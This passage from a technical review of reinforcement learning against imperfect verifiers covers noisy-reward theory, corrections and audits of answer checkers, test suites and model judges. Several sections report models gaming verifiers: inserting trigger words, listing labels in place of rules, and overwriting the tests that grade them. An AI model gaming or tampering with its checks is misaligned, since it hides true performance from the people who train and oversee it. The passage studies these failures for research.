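| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone left the model badly overconfident, with nearly all its stated confidences between 0.9 and 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On other tasks it halved the error, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 points, which is large.

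The comparison is slightly unfair to the correctness-only model, which had never been trained to state a confidence. To check this, Damani and colleagues asked it to analyse its uncertainty first, but its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without the analysis had an error of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has no calibration error. Its average squared error would be about 0.24, and RLCR's was 0.21, a modest improvement. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the RLCR model gave the correct one higher confidence about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for the correctness-only model.

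Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR and the correctness reward both reached about 73% accuracy, but calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness reward. On tasks outside mathematics, RLCR was slightly less accurate (50.9% compared with 52.5%), but its calibration error was about half as large. The improvement in calibration varied by model. On HotpotQA, calibration error fell from 0.38 with the correctness reward to 0.09 with RLCR for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

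Damani and colleagues also trained the correctness-trained model further, rewarding only a low Brier score across the whole response, not correctness. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

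## Experiments that train against a faulty verifier

The experiments in the last two sections mostly used verifiers that were nearly always right. Other researchers have trained models against verifiers with known faults, some of which they added on purpose. The results range from almost no loss of accuracy to a model that gets nearly every answer wrong. The outcome depends more on whether the policy can learn to produce the responses that the verifier wrongly accepts than on the verifier's error rate, which explains little of the range.

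### How random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate of $\rho^-$, whatever a response contains. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. With rewards of 1 and 0, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average reward is

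$$
\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \rho^+ + J\,c, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- .
$$

If a verifier accepts 10% of incorrect responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, an incorrect response receives an average reward of 0.1 instead of 0, and a correct one receives 0.8 instead of 1. The gap between these averages shrinks from 1 to $J = 0.7$. With fresh samples, adding 0.1 to both rewards does not change the expected gradient, so these errors make the gradient 30% shorter without changing its direction. If $J$ is zero, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, and if it is negative, training favours incorrect responses.

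With a KL penalty, the smaller gap lowers the final accuracy, because $J$ replaces the reward gap in the odds formula. In the earlier example, with a starting accuracy of 20% and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy is right 50% of the time when $J = 0.7$, compared with 65% for an exact verifier.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the effect of verifier errors depends on how hard the prompt is. In a large group where the verifier passes a share $q$ of responses, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $J$ is the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. On a prompt that the policy answers correctly 10% of the time, this difference is 3.33 with an exact verifier, 2.29 if the verifier rejects half the correct responses, and 1.01 if it accepts half the incorrect ones. $J$ is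 0.5 in both faulty cases. At 90% accuracy, the last two figures swap. False positives should therefore do more damage on hard prompts, and false negatives on easy ones. Gupta and Joshi describe programming experiments by Rad and colleagues that fit this pattern. At $J = 0.3$, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 for an exact verifier.

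### Training on randomly flipped test results

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 problems from MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no code block. Each time a prompt came up in the main experiment, there was a fixed chance that they would flip all the test results for all 16 responses to it. They scored the models on 90 other problems, using the correct test results. The table gives the average of each run's best score. Before training, the model scored 0.487.

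| Flip rate | $J$ | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

Choosing each run's best score can overstate how well noisy runs perform, so Plesner and colleagues also compared all runs at the same two late checkpoints. The loss was under one point at flip rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

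At a flip rate of 50%, the test results contain no information, yet the score rose by 11 points. Plesner and colleagues note that the flips never changed the −0.25 penalty for a missing code block. Early in training, many responses ran out of tokens before they finished, so the penalty alone could teach the model to finish its programs. Some of the improvement at the other flip rates may have the same cause, but the records are not enough to estimate how much.

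Flipping a whole group is also a mild error. It reverses every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is $1 - 2p$ times the correct one, where $p$ is the flip rate. If all 16 responses pass, their rewards are still equal after a flip, and the prompt has no effect on training. If the verifier instead flips each response's result independently 10% of the time, a group of 16 correct responses has an 81% chance of containing at least one flip, and training then reinforces arbitrary differences between correct programs.

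The measurements fit this account. At a flip rate of 10%, Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.864 when responses were flipped separately and 0.891 when whole groups were flipped. For GLM4-9B, the scores were 0.866 and 0.900. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per model.

Models also differ in how much verifier error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for a fixed share of questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though $J$ is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

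Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the scores the judge gave rose. Flipping 40% of groups at random had done less damage than the small judge. These were single runs, and they do not show which of the judge's errors caused the decline, but random errors would not make the reward rise while the true score fell.

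### Corrections for known error rates

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections for random errors. The backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with $(r - \rho^+)/J$, which restores the correct average rewards but needs both error rates. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by $\rho^-$ and the update for a rejected one by $\rho^- - 1$. The table uses the error rates of 10% and 20%.

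| | Accepted | Rejected | Average if correct | Average if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward | +1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

Each correction amounts to a new pair of reward values, so with fresh samples neither changes the direction of the expected gradient. The forward correction does not change its length either. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, likewise call the correction "effectively a change in learning rate". GRPO's normalization would cancel the correction completely, so Cai and colleagues pass the corrected numbers directly to the training objective in place of GRPO's normalized advantages.

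They tested the forward correction with a rule-based answer checker, which often rejects correct answers in unusual formats. To estimate how often, they sent a random sample of the rejected answers to a small language model, a procedure they call appeals. The figures are average pass@1 percentages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule | Judge alone | Rule and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
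|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule. Accepting answers that won an appeal, without the correction, did worse than the plain rule for three of the four models. Using the judge alone did worse than the plain rule for all four, and left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

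The forward correction improves performance, but the gains may not come from accounting for the verifier's error rates. Its weights of +0.2 and −0.8 emphasize failures, much as Weighted-REINFORCE does, and it does not divide by the standard deviation. Either change could help even with an exact verifier. Cai and colleagues found that performance barely depended on giving the method the right false-negative rate, as one would expect if the estimate mattered little. The correction also worked when the verifier's errors broke the method's assumptions. In one test, the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

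Neither correction can identify which verdicts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that, even with the true error rates, the forward correction failed when Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. With every reference answer replaced this way, training lost 9.8 points on average over five mathematics benchmarks.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

If a verifier's errors depend on a response's content, the policy can learn to avoid or cause them. Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can compute the true answer and so let them track accuracy and the verifier's errors at every step. They added one fault at a time to an exact verifier and trained two models with DAPO for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new questions per step. The table gives pass@1 on 500 further questions,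 in percent.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
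| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |

Egashira and colleagues divide the outcomes into three regimes. In *delay*, the model learns more slowly than it would with an exact verifier but ends up about as accurate. In *plateau*, accuracy rises and then stalls well below what an exact verifier gives. In *collapse*, accuracy eventually falls, in the worst case to almost zero.

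Random errors mostly just delayed learning, though OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of the model's correct answers. False negatives tied to a format also only delayed learning, because the model could change its format and then learn as usual. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English, and so almost every answer at first, did not stop training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

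False positives that the policy could trigger were much more damaging. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost all wrong answers by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, so training had almost no signal to improve the arithmetic. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models started with the word and still worked out the sum. When it was "python", they wrote code-like text that nobody ran and then gave an arbitrary number as the answer.

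The same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds, and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But it depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw had no effect on it.

### What decides between a plateau and a collapse

To explain why two words with the same reward had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger. They calculate each response's advantage under the exact verifier, then average over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means responses with the trigger are more often correct than other responses to the same question.

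They measured this for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
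| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases correlated with correct work led to plateaus. The model used them more and more until the verifier accepted everything, but the model kept doing the arithmetic. The effect of phrases correlated with bad work depended on how common they were at first. "Reason step by" led to collapse, and the model filled its responses with copies of the prompt. "Let me verify" was rarer, so most of the reward still went to correct answers without the phrase, and the phrase became less common. This fits the equation of Moya and colleagues, in which accepted errors become more or less common depending on their initial share and on what they have in common with correct responses.

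A verifier's error rate before training would not have predicted these results. Another comparison used one verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer and one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier makes strictly fewer errors, but training with it led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it trains the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

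The models did not exploit the flaw when the trigger "python" got a wrong answer accepted only half the time. A wrong answer with the trigger then receives an average reward of 0.5, rather than the 1 it would receive if the trigger always worked. A correct answer receives 1, so learning arithmetic still increases the reward.

Occasionally using an exact verifier also helped. When it was used on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

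### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Egashira and colleagues designed the flaws in their verifiers, so their results do not show how often ordinary verifiers have such flaws. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a loophole that arose naturally in a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes trains labeled eastbound or westbound, and the task is to find a general rule for the labels, such as that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. The usual checker tests whether the proposed rule gives the right labels for the trains in the puzzle. A model can therefore pass without finding a general rule, by listing the eastbound trains by name.

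A stricter check renames the trains and cars but keeps their properties, then tests the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list of the old names fails. An answer that passes the usual check but fails the stricter one counts as a shortcut.

GPT-5 took the shortcut on 4 of the 1,000 puzzles and GPT-5 nano on 368. On the hardest 250 puzzles, GPT-5 nano listed labels in 184 and found a real rule in only 3%. For GPT-5 mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some answers put the list in the form of a rule by naming individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may also favour hiding the shortcut, but the prompt asks for a rule, so a model may write the list that way just to follow the instructions.

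Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which they classify as trained without it, took none. This comparison is weak evidence because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts. Two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took none, though OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13.

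Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the usual checker and one with the stricter one. In the first run, the scores from both checkers rose together for about 250 steps. The score from the usual checker then kept rising while the score from the stricter one stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run trained with the stricter checker, the two scores stayed together throughout. The runs differed only in the checker, so the looser one evidently caused the shortcuts, though the experiment covered only one model and one kind of puzzle.

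### When the policy can change the tests

*Countdown-Code* (2026), by Khalifa and colleagues, lets the policy overwrite the program that tests its answers, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. Of eight models trained only with reinforcement learning, two learned to do this, and their true performance stalled.

The researchers also fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of these solutions tampered with the tests, but two of the models, both from the Qwen family, began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Tampering peaked at 80% to 90% of responses. The other four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, tampered little or not at all. Removing examples that failed the true test from the fine-tuning data prevented the inherited tampering.

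These results agree with Egashira and colleagues' findings on initial frequency. A few examples in earlier training may be enough to give reinforcement learning a behaviour to amplify.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found much less damage from natural false positives. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems in two setups that differed only in their tests. One used the original MBPP tests (about three per problem), and the other used the extra tests from MBPP+ (about 105 per problem). Each setup had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang registered the main hypotheses and the margin for an acceptable loss before collecting the data.

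The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On 292 new problems scored with extra tests, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests. The 95% upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the registered margin of 1.5. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed near 15% throughout training and did not grow when Zhang extended training to 800 steps.

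Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and judged 48% to be actually wrong. In most of the other cases the extra tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without making them more common.

A check before training predicted which problems would produce errors. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The ranking of problems by this measure had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking during training. On the problems the check flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the rest. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, showed the same pattern.

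The experiment had limited ability to detect harm because training improved accuracy on new MBPP problems by less than three points with either set of tests. A loss of 0.75 points would be at least a quarter of that improvement. The result rules out a large loss for small models and short runs but does not show that leaky tests are harmless in longer training.

### Why the loopholes had different effects

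The results probably differ because only some of the experiments have one behaviour that passes on many tasks. Listing labels passes on every train puzzle, and tampering with the tests passes on every *Countdown-Code* task, so each success makes the same behaviour more likely on the next task. A wrong MBPP program usually passes only the weak tests for its own problem. On one problem that produced many false positives, all 55 of the truly wrong programs Zhang found differed from each other, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce.

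How easily a model can earn reward by solving the task correctly may also matter. Helff and colleagues found that most shortcuts occurred on puzzles the models could rarely solve, and Gupta and Joshi report that hacking takes hold most easily when legitimate reward is scarce. On MBPP, most of the rewarded programs were correct. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was wrong, so only wrong code received positive advantage. This did no measurable harm in 400 steps of training.

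The experiments also differ in model size and in how much training changed the models. Helff and colleagues used a larger model and much more computation, and saw no divergence until step 250. A fairer comparison would train the same model against two test suites with equal false-positive rates, one with a loophole that works on every task and one with a separate loophole for each task.

### Gains from random rewards

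*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on completely random rewards can improve a model. With such rewards, $J$ is zero, so the expected gradient is also zero and training should teach the model nothing. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

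Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they say amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Suppose random advantages of +1 and −1 are equally likely, the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2, and training updates the policy several times on each batch. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72. Below that, clipping blocks further decreases but allows increases, so updates tend to push the probability back up. The upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping has no similar effect in the other direction. A rare token has limits on both sides. Random rewards can therefore favour tokens that are already likely, which improves accuracy if the model's most common approach is also one of its better ones.

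Before any training with rewards, Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model solved 20.6% of the sums when they sampled tokens at their ordinary probabilities. It solved 53.3% when they lowered the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A shift towards likely tokens can therefore raise pass@1 a lot without the model learning anything new, so a large rise is weak evidence that the reward contained useful information.

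Other researchers attribute the gains to contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before reinforcement learning. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards might then help the model recall answers it had already memorised. This would explain why the gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, but clipping could also produce smaller gains on problems where the model's usual approach works less well.

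A later reply disputes both accounts. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. It also reports that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen alone could not explain. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

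Contamination may be only part of the explanation, but the evidence for it also matters for many experiments that don't use random rewards. Any gain that Qwen2.5-Math shows on MATH-500, including with a faulty verifier, could partly reflect memorised problems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

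## Audits of how often verifiers are wrong

An audit measures a verifier's error rates without training a model. The auditor obtains a trusted label for each response in a fixed set, runs the verifier on the set, and counts the incorrect responses it accepts and the correct ones it rejects. In published audits, common answer matchers reject between 5% and 65% of correct answers, depending on the questions, and some language models used as judges accept most of a set of responses that contain no answer.

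### Obtaining trusted labels

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 100 sampled tasks, with two outputs for each, one that should pass and one that should fail. Two annotators judged all 200 outputs blind and agreed on 96% of them, and adjudication settled the rest. The verifier accepted two of the invalid outputs and rejected two of the valid ones, an error rate of 2% for each kind. With only 100 outputs of each kind, either true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. The labels that the researchers had assigned in advance were also wrong in four cases, the same number of errors as the verifier made.

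Audits of answer checkers often report precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. Recall is therefore one minus the false-negative rate, but precision also depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 10% of incorrect ones. Its precision is 99% for a policy that is right 90% of the time and 53% for one that is right 10% of the time.

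### Answer matchers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) audited three widely used rule-based checkers. They collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference answer. Two people then labelled 1,000 examples, including some general science questions. GPT-4o agreed closely with them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance).

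All three checkers had a precision of at least 0.98, so an answer that passed was almost always right. Recall was much lower. The table gives recall on responses from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last column covers a set of questions from science, finance and other fields.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
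| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

In one case a checker rejected the correct answer 45° because the reference answer was written as π/4. Checkers also accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stronger models solving more complex questions, whose answers are harder to match with rules.

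*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked only at rejected responses. They generated four responses to each problem in a set of more than 250,000 and kept the 226,000 that had a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker. Two language models then judged each response, which counted as a false negative only if both called it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were right. A manual review of 200 of them found one mistake. The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

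In the *TinyV* audit, 38.5% of the rejected responses were correct. This is not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected. The share of rejections that are correct also depends on how often the policy is right. If a verifier rejects 10% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, 29% of its rejections are correct when the policy is right 80% of the time, but only 2% are when the policy is right 20% of the time. The abstract of *TinyV* gives 38.5% as a share of all responses, of which there were about a million, and so overstates the share wrongly rejected roughly fourfold. The false-negative rate in this audit was probably near 10%, or somewhat higher if many responses had no boxed answer.

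An auditor who constructs the test answers does not need a person or a model to label them. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection of a rewrite is an error. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, and counted crashes and timeouts separately from rejections.

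| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same library under different settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the default setting, so much of the problem should be easy to fix. These percentages do not estimate how often Math-Verify rejects real responses, because Xin did not weight the rewrites by how often models produce them. Math-Verify's recall on mathematics was between 0.88 and 0.95 on the real responses in Huang and colleagues' audit.

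Xin also tested wrong answers that differ from the reference by one. Three of the checkers rejected them all. The cascade accepted 16% of those it judged. Because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, it accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest. An auditor who tested only references below 10,000 would have measured a false-positive rate of zero.

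Developers can run this kind of comparison before they choose a verifier. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes running several checkers on the same responses and examining their verdicts by hand. The model's developers used Math-Verify but warn that it can still misjudge answers in unusual formats and problems with several answers.

### Unit tests

A test suite accepts any program that behaves correctly on the inputs it includes, so auditors add tests to find incorrect programs that it accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, by a factor of 80 lowered measured pass@k by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. The added tests need checking too. Zhang found that on MBPP, about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were not wrong.

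Tests for software repair often make the opposite error. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of a benchmark of 500 real software issues, each with tests that decide whether a patch resolves it. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of these 138 problems.

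In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required particular implementation details. One test file imports a function by name, so a patch that does not define a function with that name fails before the test can check its behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the task did not request. In OpenAI's example, a change to the SymPy mathematics library fixed three separate issues. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix correctly and still failed.

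The 59.4% figure is a share of the problems that OpenAI selected because a strong model struggled with them, and it amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The 362 problems that were not selected were at least solvable, since o3 solved them consistently, but their tests might still accept wrong patches. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Rajan that searched for this error. An automated attacker that could revise its attempts found a patch known to be wrong that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Stricter tests written by a language model did not reliably help, because 61.9% of them wrongly rejected the reference patch.

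OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The public set has 731 tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, so about 220 would be broken if the estimate applies to that set. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person separately audited the whole benchmark and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two audits may have used different standards, but both found overly strict tests and unclear tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* traces these faults to the way the benchmark takes its tasks from real software projects.

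Both benchmarks are evaluation suites, but developers also use repository tests as rewards, as in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. In training, a correct patch for a broken task would receive no reward. The audits count broken tasks, so they do not give a false-negative rate, which would also require knowing how many correct patches each broken task rejects.

### Model judges on ordinary and contentless responses

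Huang and colleagues also tested language models as judges on the responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, which are harder than average. For 471 problems, they then gave the judges answers with no mathematical content, either stray symbols or meaningless text. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted these answers.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Stray symbols accepted | Meaningless text accepted |
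|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.51 | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 29.7% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses did not reliably predict these failures. The general-verifier judge had the best recall but accepted nearly a fifth of the meaningless answers. xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other judges write out their reasoning first, which Huang and colleagues suggest gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict. Larger judges did better in some cases, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted an average of 12% of misleading answers across all types, compared with 1.2% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B.

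How often a judge accepts wrong answers depends heavily on the text used in the test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-72B accepted contentless responses 66.8% of the time. The average rates in that study were 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. The same judge can therefore have a low rate in one audit and a much higher one in another, and a low rate shows only that the judge rejected most of the examples the auditor tried.

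Even a grader that is otherwise accurate can fail on empty answers. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a model grader on 473 constructed cases, including answers in unusual notation and integers that were off by one. The grader made three errors, all on the 100 empty answers. In this system, a program rejects empty answers before the grader reads them.

Gupta and Joshi report that a language model verifier tested by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500 had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, while a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives. Wrong answers are harder to filter out when they are plausible. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested judges that read whole solutions, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and included solutions with a wrong final answer that was consistent with the rest of the text. Qwen3.6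 accepted 71% of these when the answer was within 1% of the right value and 26% when it was more than double that value. DeepSeek's V4-Flash accepted 34% and 9%. A judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did worst on the large errors, accepting 49%, and gave mixed verdicts on 22% of unaltered solutions when it judged each one three times.

For rubrics, the auditor has to check the verdict on each criterion. Gupta and Joshi found that one weak judge had a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. The trusted labels in that audit came from a panel of frontier models, but another study found that the errors of nine frontier judges overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent votes. An audit of verdicts also cannot detect a badly chosen criterion, because even a perfect judge would apply it as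 written.

### Formal statements

A proof checker such as Lean's certifies only the theorem as stated, so it cannot detect a mistake in translating the intended problem into that statement. For example, a translation might require a number to be both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and a trivial proof passes. Lean's conventions can also change a problem's meaning. Its subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

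Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automated checks on five widely used sets of Lean theorems and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 are mechanically certified, meaning that a program confirmed the fault, for instance by finding a counterexample to the stated theorem. The rest are weaker evidence, and the share of wrong theorems can't be inferred from the number of findings. The faults can raise scores, when a statement is so easy that a prover can succeed without solving the intended problem, or lower them, when a statement is false and so can't be proved.

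Comparing a new translation with a trusted one is also difficult. *SemantEq* (2026) tests tools that decide whether two formal statements are equivalent. The paper's own tool never accepted a non-equivalent pair in the test set, but it recognized only 65.6% of the equivalent ones. An earlier tool, BEq+, recognized 61.8% of the equivalent pairs, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. If either tool were used to reward a model for translating problems, it would reject more than a third of the correct translations, assuming the model's translations resembled the test pairs.

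*Fyan* (2026) describes an audit that compares Lean statements with the mathematical text they are meant to express. The trusted labels used to score the audit are themselves uncertain. Under the original labels, it raised 39 false alarms, but re-examination showed that 29 of those statements did differ from the text, so the labels were wrong. The audit also missed 46 inconsistencies, each time because its judge classified a real difference as a harmless conversion.

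### Testing a verifier with generated faults

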